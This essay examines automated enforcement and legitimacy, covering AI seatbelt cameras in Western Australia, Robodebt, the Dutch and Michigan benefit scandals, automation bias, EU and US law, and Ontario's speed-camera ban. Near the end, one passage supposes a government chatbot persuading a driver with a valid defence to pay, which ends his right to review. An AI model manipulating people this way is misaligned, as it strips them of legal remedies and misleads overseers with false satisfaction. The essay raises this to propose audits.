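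Automation also leaves much discretion with the people who run the system. Police in Victoria choose the camera sites, and they recorded 90 percent of them as having a history of crashes linked to distraction or seatbelts. Auditors sampled 33 sites and found no crash records for 15 of them, and the available crash data was often not enough to tell whether a phone or seatbelt had played a part. Police therefore couldn't show that they had chosen the sites fairly, though this isn't evidence of unfair selection.

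These choices will matter more as machines learn to detect more kinds of offence. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* warns that AI could drastically expand the range of laws that governments can enforce automatically. Most people would want the police to catch every violent criminal, but probably not every jaywalker. A city should reconsider its jaywalking fine before it uses cameras to catch jaywalkers, because it set the fine when almost nobody had to pay it.

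## How can a person contest an automated penalty?

Even a careful camera programme fines some innocent drivers, and others who have a good excuse that no photograph could show. Both need a way to get the fine cancelled. In Western Australia, about 60 percent of the drivers who asked for a review of an AI-detected seatbelt fine succeeded, but only about 6 percent of those fined asked for one. Several governments have done much worse with benefits, using software to demand money from people and leaving them to prove that they didn't owe it. Human reviewers can correct many of a machine's mistakes, but only if they have the time, information and power to do so.

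### What a usable challenge needs

With most automated penalties, people get a voice only after the decision, so a lot depends on what happens when they object. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people won't accept a system as rightful just because it performs well. They also need what he calls a credible second look, with a challenge that ordinary people can use, an impartial reviewer and a remedy that works. In practice, a person needs:

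- a notice that reaches them and names the offence or debt
- the evidence, such as the photograph or the income figures
- reasons that connect the evidence to the rule
- enough time to reply
- a decision-maker who can change the result
- no penalty until the challenge is over

Notice, an explanation of the penalty, time to appeal and a fair tribunal depend on one another. Six months to appeal does little to help someone who can't find out how the agency calculated his debt. If the notice went to an old address, he may not benefit much from a fair tribunal either.

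### A seatbelt fine in Western Australia

Western Australia began fining drivers with AI cameras on 8 October 2025. The cameras photograph the inside of cars from above to detect phone use and badly worn seatbelts, and also measure speed. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, software deletes images that show no suspected offence, and at least two people independently check each remaining image before the state issues a fine. A seatbelt fine is A$550, and the driver also gets demerit points.

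The notice goes to the person responsible for the vehicle. The WA Department of Transport's sample notice for a red-light camera, *Traffic Infringement Notice*, names the offence, the regulation, the time and the place. It also states that the law presumes the owner was driving unless he identifies someone else or explains why he can't. The owner therefore has to help establish who committed the offence, though this is usually easy for him and hard for the state.

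According to the state transport department's *Traffic infringements* page, he can view the camera images online and ask the department for a review if "special or extraordinary circumstances" led to the offence. He can support the request with documents such as a doctor's report, but a clean driving record doesn't count. The department takes no further action until it decides whether to cancel the fine or let it stand. He can choose a court hearing instead, but he can't withdraw once the court process has started. If he loses, he gets a recorded conviction and may have to pay costs.

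On paper, this meets most of the conditions. The main trap is that a driver who has paid can no longer ask for a review, go to court, name another driver or see the images online. Paying the first instalment also ends his right to a review or a hearing, so a driver who can't afford A$550 at once may give up his challenge just by starting to pay gradually.

By 17 April 2026, the state had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, according to WhichCar, an Australian motoring site. Drivers asked for 3,381 reviews, and the department cancelled 2,043 fines. *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* (Bunch) reports that the police minister, Reece Whitby, said this was less than 4 percent of all fines and told drivers who felt wronged that they would "get a fair crack".

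The true share of bad fines could be higher or lower than 4 percent. It would be higher if many of the 94 percent who didn't ask for a review had a good case but found it easier to pay. We can't assume that 60 percent of them would have won, because people with strong cases are more likely to object. The share could be lower because some fines were cancelled for reasons other than a mistake by the camera or the reviewers. The department waived some because drivers had received several in quick succession, before they could have known about the first.

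Challenges have become more successful since then. WhichCar reported that by September 2026 the state had issued over 81,000 seatbelt fines and drivers had overturned about 5,700. That is roughly 27,000 more fines and 3,700 more cancellations than before, although some of the cancellations probably concerned older fines.

The police have also dropped hundreds of cases because they saw "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction, as it was hard to prove that drivers knew their passengers weren't properly belted. Some drivers told reporters that a child had briefly put the sash under an arm, or that a passenger's belt had slipped while he reached for something. Even if the photographs were accurate and the two people who checked them were right about the belt, they couldn't tell from a photograph what the driver knew. A speeding driver's explanation often makes no legal difference, but in these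 cases it could decide the outcome, and the state heard it only after issuing the fine.

### Drivers who had already paid

In *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026), Julie Freeman, the state opposition's spokeswoman on road safety, asks what the government will say to drivers who paid instead of contesting the fine. She exaggerates when she calls the withdrawn fines identical to the ones these drivers paid, because the police say they drop a case when the driver has a reasonable defence. But some of the drivers who paid must have had the same defence. The state could write to everyone who paid for a passenger's seatbelt offence and offer a late review.

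Two other Australian governments recently dealt with legal faults that each affected thousands of fines. In Canberra, a legal document authorising the cameras mentioned phones but not seatbelts, which cast doubt on about 13,000 fines. Authorities treat the roughly 6,500 fines that drivers had already paid as "settled", and the demerit points stand. Other drivers can dispute theirs. Officials argue that the photographs are still correct and that only their admissibility in court is in question. South Australia's police instead withdrew 8,000 speeding fines, worth A$4.7 million, after finding that mobile cameras had not complied with requirements, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026).

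South Australia's approach seems fairer to drivers who are merely cautious, because the result doesn't depend on who had the time and confidence to complain. Canberra's approach rewards drivers who hold out, which teaches people to resist fines.

6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) reports that a campaign group called the technology "robo-debt on wheels" just before four more fixed cameras in Western Australia were due to start issuing fines. The comparison is harsh because the cameras at least photograph the alleged offence, while Robodebt had no evidence of that kind.

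### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt, an Australian federal scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to recover overpaid benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why, and anyone who didn't explain well enough got a debt.

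Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

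| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but this doesn't cancel the error because she received no benefits then. The method would have worked for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, particularly students and people without standard full-time jobs, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging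 lacked basic common sense*.

The mistake involved no advanced AI. A person with a calculator would have made it too, but automation repeated it hundreds of thousands of times, much faster than a person could have.

### Who had to prove the debt

Under Australian law, the department had to be satisfied that a person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. An average of annual income can't establish that, as a lawyer explains in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Robodebt avoided this requirement by treating a mismatch between the average and the person's reported income as a debt unless the person disproved it.

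The woman in the example would have had to prove that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps several years earlier. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find old payslips and bank statements, even though the department had the power to demand these documents itself. The burden therefore fell on the people, who were less able to meet it than the department. A car owner who has to say who was driving last month has a much easier task.

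The government also imposed the penalty early, by taking money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach of the Federal Court in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Some people appealed and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department accepted those losses and kept using averaging against everyone else. The tribunal's first tier didn't publish its decisions, so other people couldn't easily learn that it had rejected the method. Appeals can correct individual penalties without stopping the error behind them, unless someone is required to change the rule when appeals keep succeeding.

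### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had good reason to know about the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials passed on advice to ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. But by March, the proposal for the Cabinet stated no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

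The Cabinet expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the Robodebt scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the findings, notes that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it for almost three more years. Better software would not have solved this, because the people in charge continued despite being warned.

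Some recipients had been overpaid. The settlement has a category for people who owed at least as much as the department had collected, once it recalculated their debts properly. The government could have found these people lawfully by asking employers for fortnightly figures, though at a higher cost per case.

### Compensation

The government began refunding the money in 2020. A class action led to a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then revealed documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

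In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of further harm. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

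About 125,000 people have registered, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The government expects payments to start before the end of 2026. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. Offering a fixed sum without further proof is at least a sensible reversal of how Robodebt treated people, because they no longer have to search for old payslips to get some money back.

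### Dutch parents and Michigan's unemployed

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Amnesty International reported that the officials who checked high-scoring applications weren't told the reasons for the scores. A parent who had missed a signature or a small payment could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros.

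Dutch parents could ask officials to review their cases and could appeal to the courts, but the most serious failure was the lack of a decision-maker willing to change the result. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that the law required it to reclaim the full amount, however small the error. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

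In Michigan, notice was the first safeguard to fail. From October 2013, software called MiDAS checked unemployment claims for fraud. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer used after finding work. If the person didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also spread a person's earnings across a quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

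The state later re-examined the fraud findings. Some 85 percent of the about 40,000 that the software had made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the about 22,600 in which a person had played some part.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

In Michigan, findings with some human involvement were wrong about half as often as those without any, so the staff may have prevented many false accusations. They still got nearly half of their cases wrong. The cases that went to a person may also have been different from the start, so the lower error rate may not be due to human review.

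Traffic cameras provide better evidence that reviewers can be useful. Reviewers in Queensland reject about 95 percent of the software's flags. In New South Wales, the AI flagged 85,328 possible seatbelt offences in the first year and the state issued 72,104 fines, so reviewers rejected about 16 percent, according to *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines*. The lower rate could mean that the New South Wales software passes on fewer doubtful images, or that its reviewers accept more of them. The rejection rate doesn't show which is true, and the state hasn't published how many fines it later withdrew.

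The usual worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight. Students with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more events than students without one, and some followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes bad algorithms easier to defend.

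Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported more reassuring evidence in 2023 from three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare scandal had just made them more careful. These findings suggest that reviewers don't defer to algorithms more than to people, though they may still defer too much to advice in general.

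The time reviewers have for each case probably matters a great deal. Queensland's camera company checked 2.7 million flags in 2024. At ten seconds each, this would take about 7,500 hours, or a year's work for four or five full-time staff. At a minute each, it would take more than 25 staff. Ten seconds may be enough to tell a phone from a wallet, but nobody could check several years of someone's earnings that fast. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated system. Cigna disputed the report, but a doctor could hardly read a patient's file in that time.

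Who the reviewers work for also matters. The government told the Queensland Parliament that the state's first reviewers work for the company that runs the AI. They may know the software's weaknesses better than anyone, but their employer benefits if the software looks accurate. The state revenue office's second check reduces this problem. In Western Australia, the department that issues a fine also reviews it, so a driver who wants an independent decision has to risk going to court.

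Reviewers also miss mistakes in steps they don't check. Between November 2021 and August 2023, a design fault in Queensland wrongly gave drivers double demerit points for a passenger's seatbelt offence, as the state's transport minister explained in *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023). This could have happened even if reviewers had judged every photograph correctly. The fault led to 626 wrongful licence suspensions, according to CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*.

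A government could test its reviewers by secretly adding images of drivers known to be innocent to their queue and counting how many they approve for a penalty. The tests would be cheap and would keep reviewers alert as the software improves and real mistakes become rarer.

### Legal rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A law can allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Police work generally falls under a separate directive, which bans harmful decisions made solely by machine unless a law authorises them and gives people at least the right to human intervention. Whether the GDPR or the directive covers a traffic fine can depend on who issues it and how the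 country classifies the offence.

The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if an official really examines each photograph. Having an official approve everything shouldn't be enough to avoid the ban. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials nearly always follow might count as an automated decision, while a camera flag that they reject 19 times out of 20 would not. In February 2025, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

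The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as keeping accurate records and assigning human overseers who know about automation bias. It also gives people a right to an explanation when such a system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. The high-risk list covers some law enforcement uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending, and AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits.

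These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The right to an explanation will probably be of little use before then, since it depends on the high-risk list. The Act's outright bans have applied since February 2025. They include predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and most live facial recognition by police in public places.

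The Act will still have gaps after 2027. Lewis Silkin notes that not every AI system used in law enforcement counts as high-risk, and a camera that only detects phones doesn't clearly fit any entry on the high-risk list. A European version of Robodebt might also fall outside the Act, because dividing a year's income by 26 is probably too simple to count as AI. The GDPR would still apply to it, since Article 22 covers any automated decision, however simple the method.

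### Due process in the United States

Americans have no general equivalent of Article 22. They rely mainly on the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

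This test gives little protection against a small traffic fine. A $35 ticket is a minor loss, a photograph is fairly good evidence, and a hearing before every ticket would be expensive. In 2009, a federal appeals court let Chicago fine a car's owner for a red-light violation even if someone else had been driving. The test gives much more protection to someone accused of benefit fraud, who could lose thousands of dollars because of a method that is usually wrong. Making sure a letter reaches that person and having a human read the reply would prevent many errors at modest cost.

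Legal scholars have argued since at least 2008 that automated decisions require more than this. Abiri describes Danielle Citron's case for "technological due process" suited to decisions made by code, and Ashley Deeks's argument that judges should sometimes demand an explanation of an algorithm. Without a record of how the software reached its decision, a judge may have nothing to review. A White House memo of April 2025 directs federal agencies to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when AI makes a high-impact decision about them. The memo doesn't bind the states and cities that run most traffic cameras and unemployment offices.

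Enforcing these rights can take years, as it did in Michigan. In 2019, a federal appeals court allowed people accused of fraud through MiDAS to sue state officials for denying them proper notice and a hearing. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could also seek damages from the state itself. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, seven years after it had stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone.

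## When does the public trust the authority behind the machine, and is that trust deserved?

Drivers who wonder why a camera is there have to judge the motives of the people who installed it. The city may want the fines, the company that runs the cameras may want a bigger contract, and the police may want the pictures for something else. Ontario's government banned speed cameras in 2025, saying that cities were using them to make money. The cameras had cut speeding by nearly half, and more people opposed the ban than supported it. The public can also trust an authority too easily, because a courteous message or a token human check can make enforcement seem fairer without improving it.

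### Ontario's "cash grab"

Premier Doug Ford's government, which banned Ontario's speed cameras, had also let cities start using them. In 2019, it allowed cameras in school zones and in "community safety zones", stretches of road where pedestrians need extra protection. Global News reports that the office of Kinga Surma, then the associate transport minister, said, "This is about protecting vulnerable road users".

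Toronto began with 50 speed cameras in 2020 and had 150 by early 2025. It issued about C$40 million in fines in 2024 and over C$45 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Barrie 360. One camera on Parkside Drive issued more than 70,000 tickets, worth C$7.5 million, and vandals cut it down several times (Choghri, 2026, *Toronto streets 'significantly' more dangerous one year after speed camera ban*).

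Ford announced the ban on 25 September 2025. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Protecting Taxpayers by Banning Municipal Speed Cameras* (2025) quotes him as saying that "too many municipalities are using speed cameras as a cash grab" when governments should be making life more affordable. The government's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* adds that cameras don't stop drivers from speeding in the moment, because the ticket arrives weeks later. The province promised C$210 million for speed bumps, roundabouts, signs and extra policing instead.

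On 20 October, the Ontario government introduced a bill to ban municipal speed cameras, and it limited debate and public consultation. The bill passed ten days later by 69 votes to 41, according to CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025), and took effect on 14 November.

### Speeding with and without the cameras

The complaint about late tickets is reasonable, but cameras can still slow drivers down. Researchers from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids and Toronto Metropolitan University studied 250 school zones between 2020 and 2022. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports that the cameras reduced the number of speeding vehicles by 45 percent.

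The ban provided a second test. The City of Toronto's *Safety Impacts of Cancellation of the ASE Program* (2026) compared speeds at 104 sites before and after the cameras were turned off.

| Speed over the limit | Share of vehicles with cameras | Share after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km/h | 18.4% | 35.7% |
| 11–15 km/h | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 16 km/h or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |

Overall, the share of vehicles that were speeding rose from about 20 to 44 percent. That means it had been 53 percent lower with the cameras, which is close to what the hospital's researchers found. The staff didn't compare these streets with streets that never had cameras, so the season or the traffic may explain some of the increase. But speeding fell when the cameras arrived and rose when they left, and it's hard to think of another cause that would explain both changes. Ottawa also reported more speeding at its former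 camera sites, according to Global News.

Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, overstated these results when she told reporters of a "Four hundred per cent increase in speeds". Her figure seems to come from the last row of the table, where the share of vehicles going at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by about 380 percent. The speed that 85 percent of drivers stay at or below rose by only 4.8 km/h.

It's also too early to blame the ban for deaths. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of each of the previous four years. Only two of the 25 happened within 100 metres of a former camera site, and city staff wrote that they would need a longer period to measure any effect.

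Ford called Toronto's data "a bunch of hogwash". Global News reports in *Transparency law changes block release of Ford government speed cameras studies* that a change in the law blocked journalists' attempts to find out what information his own government had considered. Residents can therefore check the city's evidence for the cameras but not the province's studies of them.

### Suspicious but in favour

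In polls, more Ontarians opposed the ban than supported it. In October 2025, 49 percent disapproved and 34 percent approved (Valentin, *Ontario*, 2025). Shortly after the ban took effect, 49 percent called it the wrong move and 38 percent the right one (Angus Reid Institute, *Need for speed?*, 2025). Opinion split along party lines, with about 60 percent of people who had voted for Ford's party supporting the ban and over two-thirds of those who had voted for the two main opposition parties opposing it. Ford's party led by 14 points in Valentin's poll, so the ban doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

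Valentin's firm asked people whether they sided with mayors and police, who said that cameras improve safety, or with Ford, who called them a cash grab. 54 percent sided with the mayors and police, and 36 percent with Ford. But people can believe both. *Most Toronto, GTA residents want more speed cameras* (Burman, 2026) reports that 68 percent of Torontonians wanted more cameras a year after the ban, while the pollster said that almost half agreed with Ford about the cash grab. These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so some residents must want more cameras even though they consider them a cash grab. The pollster also said that seven in ten think cameras work, which may be why some people support them despite that suspicion.

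Support was highest in households earning C$50,000 or less, at 75 percent, compared with 60 percent in those earning C$100,000 or more. Ford had presented the ban as help with the cost of living. Poorer residents may drive less and so have less to lose from cameras, but the poll doesn't give their reasons.

Chow wants speed cameras back, starting with main roads, where speed bumps would slow fire engines. Marano (2026) reports in *Former Ottawa police chief pitching return of speed cameras* that in November 2026 a former Ottawa police chief suggested new rules to encourage the province to allow cameras again.

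### Does spending the fines on safety help?

When critics call speed cameras a cash grab, cities usually promise to spend the money on road safety. The City of Brampton said that fines would cover the cameras' costs and any surplus would go to projects such as road safety. The city of Barrie spent all its camera revenue on road safety and traffic calming, but had already decided to phase out its cameras before the province announced the ban, according to *Barrie's Automated Speed Enforcement program will end November 14* (2025). The promise clearly wasn't enough to save Barrie's cameras, but this doesn't prove that it fails, since residents may not have known about it and the council may have had other reasons for its decision.

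The promise can also give a city a new reason to want speeding to continue. Toronto used the fines to pay for school crossing guards and 18 traffic police officers, at a cost of C$35.1 million a year. If every driver had slowed down, the city would have had to find that money elsewhere. Chow defended this safety work by warning that as many as 1,000 people might lose their jobs because of the ban, which also confirmed that the city depended on the fines.

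Giving up revenue is better evidence of good motives. In the City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Update* (2025), staff planned three changes to "maintain and enhance public trust":

- larger warning signs
- no second ticket from the same camera for at least seven days, so that drivers have time to learn of the first
- no enforcement at night or on weekends, when schools are mostly empty

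The seven-day rule would have addressed an obvious unfairness and cost the city only about C$495,000 a year in fines. The shorter hours would have cost C$24.3 million. They are harder to defend on safety grounds, because children also cross the road on Saturdays, but a city that only wanted money would probably not have proposed them. The changes were due to start on 15 November, one day after the ban took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have won people over.

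Toronto may also have failed to explain its existing rules. Nearly two-thirds of Ontarians told Valentin's firm they would support cameras restricted to school zones, a limit that more or less existed already. The law had always restricted cameras to school and community safety zones, and over 90 percent of Toronto's original sites were next to schools.

In an opinion piece for Traffic Technology Today, the transport consultant Nick Reed argues that drivers see a camera as a trap when the speed limit doesn't match the look of the road. He advises authorities to explain why they set the limit and what danger it is meant to reduce. He doesn't test this advice, but it fits what happened in Chicago, where the busiest cameras stood on wide roads that encouraged speeding.

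### Companies that want more cameras

Drivers who suspect that someone is profiting from a camera are sometimes right. In 2016, a jury convicted John Bills, a former Chicago transport official, of taking bribes from Redflex, the company that ran the city's red-light cameras. Redflex had hired a friend of Bills as a contractor and paid the friend more as the city added cameras. Much of that money went to Bills. The company later paid Chicago $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

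The usual safeguard is to pay the company a flat fee instead of a share of each fine, so that it gains nothing from a doubtful ticket. Illinois law forbids paying camera companies by the number of tickets. But a company paid a flat fee for each camera still earns more if the city installs more of them, which is what Redflex was paying Bills to arrange. A fixed price for the whole programme would remove more of the temptation, as long as the company has no say in where the cameras go.

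A vendor can gain influence from owning the enforcement system as well as from how it is paid. In Toronto, officers designated by the province reviewed the images, but the vendor owned the system they used. The city would have had to pay C$36,000 to update the software for its seven-day rule.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether flat fees make drivers more trusting. Most drivers probably don't know how the company is paid, so a flat fee may make a programme more trustworthy without changing anyone's opinion of it.

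### Pictures taken for one purpose and used for another

In 2016, San Diego's council approved new streetlights that would save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. The lights also had cameras, and police began using the footage in 2018, before most residents knew the cameras existed. Police went on to use it in hundreds of investigations. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020.

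The council then required itself to consult a privacy board of residents before approving surveillance technology, and to make these decisions openly. In 2023, the board advised the council to reject a police plan for streetlight cameras that would also read number plates, but the council approved it.

Western Australia's camera software deletes pictures that show no suspected offence, so nobody can reuse them. This protects the great majority of drivers more reliably than a promise not to reuse the pictures, which would bind only the people who made it. However, auditors can't check deleted pictures for offences the software missed. The state could keep a small random sample for them, with faces and number plates blurred.

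The evidence that deletion rules improve trust is indirect. People ask for them in interviews, but that doesn't show they would trust a system more if it had them.

### Who accepts police AI

People who trust the police tend to accept new police technology, according to research summarised in The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and policing* (2022). This correlation may exist because some people are more comfortable with authority in general. But in the British experiment on reporting crime online, a prompt meant to evoke trust in the police increased support for the service, so trust probably causes some of the acceptance.

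If so, a police force with a good reputation can easily introduce a bad system, while a distrusted one may struggle to introduce a good one. Distrust also varies between groups. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 39 percent of the public were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people. An average that suggests consent can hide the concern of most people in the communities that the police watch most. In the same survey, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier.

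Americans also support some uses of AI in enforcement, at least in the abstract. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, 61 percent thought AI should play at least a small role in identifying suspects in a crime, and 70 percent said the same of finding fraud in benefit claims. Respondents were probably imagining a system that works, but when Michigan used software to find such fraud, most of the findings it made on its own were wrong.

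Interviews give a better idea of the conditions that people attach to their support. For *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (2023), Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson analysed 111 interviews from eight countries about police use of AI against cybercrime and terrorism. The participants' suggestions included:

- an independent body to supervise the police and enforce the rules
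- regular evaluation of each tool, including its errors, biases and effect on crime
- a human to make the final decision
- no use of the data for other purposes or by other companies
- blurred faces for people who aren't suspects, and early deletion of irrelevant data
- training for police staff and education for the public

Only a few participants wanted the police to stop using AI altogether. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that people worry more about how the police use AI than about whether they use it. That may be true, but the researchers asked what police should do to protect people "from negative effects of AI systems". This wording implies that the police will have such systems, so it doesn't encourage anyone to reject them. The participants were also not a representative sample, and they were discussing terrorists and hackers rather than their own driving.

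Some of the participants' wishes conflict with how AI cameras work. They said the police shouldn't collect information on everyone, but a camera that detects phone use has to photograph every driver to find the few holding a phone. Deleting or blurring the images can limit this intrusion but can't prevent it.

### Trust that is too easily won

Some participants also wanted the police to publicise cases in which AI had helped. The Strategist describes an experiment in which people who read about supposedly successful uses of AI were more likely to support wider police use of it, and even judged the way it made decisions to be trustworthy. A few true success stories could have this effect even if the system usually failed, so the police could mislead people without saying anything false. Publishing the number of false positives alongside the successes would help people judge the system better.

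Procedural justice has the same problem. The psychologist Robert MacCoun called it a double-edged sword in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), because an authority can use the appearance of a fair process to win acceptance for decisions that don't deserve it. In the experiments, a mention of "applicable regulations", a judge's brief look or a robot guard's "Hello" was enough to raise fairness ratings.

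An agency that wants higher ratings could therefore spend its money on wording instead of reducing its error rate. The Strategist article comes close to recommending this when it argues that broader trust in the police will sustain confidence in their AI "regardless of the degree of algorithmic transparency and explainability". The article also favors transparency, but if trust in the police is enough to make people accept a system, the police have less reason to open it to inspection.

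The risk that public trust is undeserved grows when an AI system can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

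Suppose a driver in Western Australia gets a fine because his passenger's seatbelt slipped while he was watching the road. He may have a good defence if he didn't know the belt had slipped. If he asks a chatbot about the fine, it could sympathise, tell him how many people die without seatbelts, and convince him to pay, which would end his right to a review. The agency would see a satisfied driver and one fewer appeal, and a survey would record a gain in perceived legitimacy.

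Nobody has shown that a government chatbot does this, and giving money to charity is quite different from paying a fine. The British experiment in which politeness did little for a police chatbot is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot can persuade with arguments as well as manners. Persuasion can also help people, for example when it keeps a driver with no defence out of an expensive court case. Independent lawyers could check whether people were helped or harmed by examining a sample of cases in which they dropped their objections after talking to the chatbot. If many of those people would have won, the chatbot's high ratings would be a warning sign.

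### A claim that people can refuse

One reply to this objection comes from Bottoms and Tankebe, who describe legitimacy as a dialogue that never ends. A power-holder claims the right to rule, the audience responds, and the power-holder may then change the claim. A courteous letter is only the first claim, so it can't settle the matter. People can withdraw their acceptance when they learn that the fine was wrong or that nobody had really checked it.

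The reply works only if people can find out what is wrong and their refusal has some effect. Robodebt was hardly a dialogue, since the public didn't learn of the early legal warnings for years and the government continued the scheme after losing at the tribunal. A very persuasive chatbot threatens the first condition because people it has talked out of their doubts don't look for mistakes.

In Ontario, it is harder to say whose refusal should count. Vandals cut down the cameras with power tools and the elected legislature voted lawfully to reject them, but most people in Toronto would have kept them. The idea of a dialogue doesn't determine which of these views should prevail, although a vote after open debate has a stronger claim than one after rushed consultation, and both have a stronger claim than vandalism.

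The law professor Gilad Abiri wants the public to have a say in AI systems before anyone deploys them. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he argues that AI lacks legitimacy because people often can't follow its reasoning and because it doesn't belong to a political community whose members share values and argue over them. He builds on a method from the AI company Anthropic, which trains its models to follow a written list of principles. He proposes that citizens help write those principles through assemblies, hearings and online consultations, and that developers be required to use them in any advanced model that operates in the country.

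Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and a city with a few speed cameras doesn't need anything so elaborate. Its residents could still help decide the speed tolerance, the hours of operation and how long to keep the pictures. But consultation can be as meaningless as token human review. San Diego's privacy board was properly consulted and opposed the cameras, but the council bought them anyway.

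## How should an AI enforcement agent behave?

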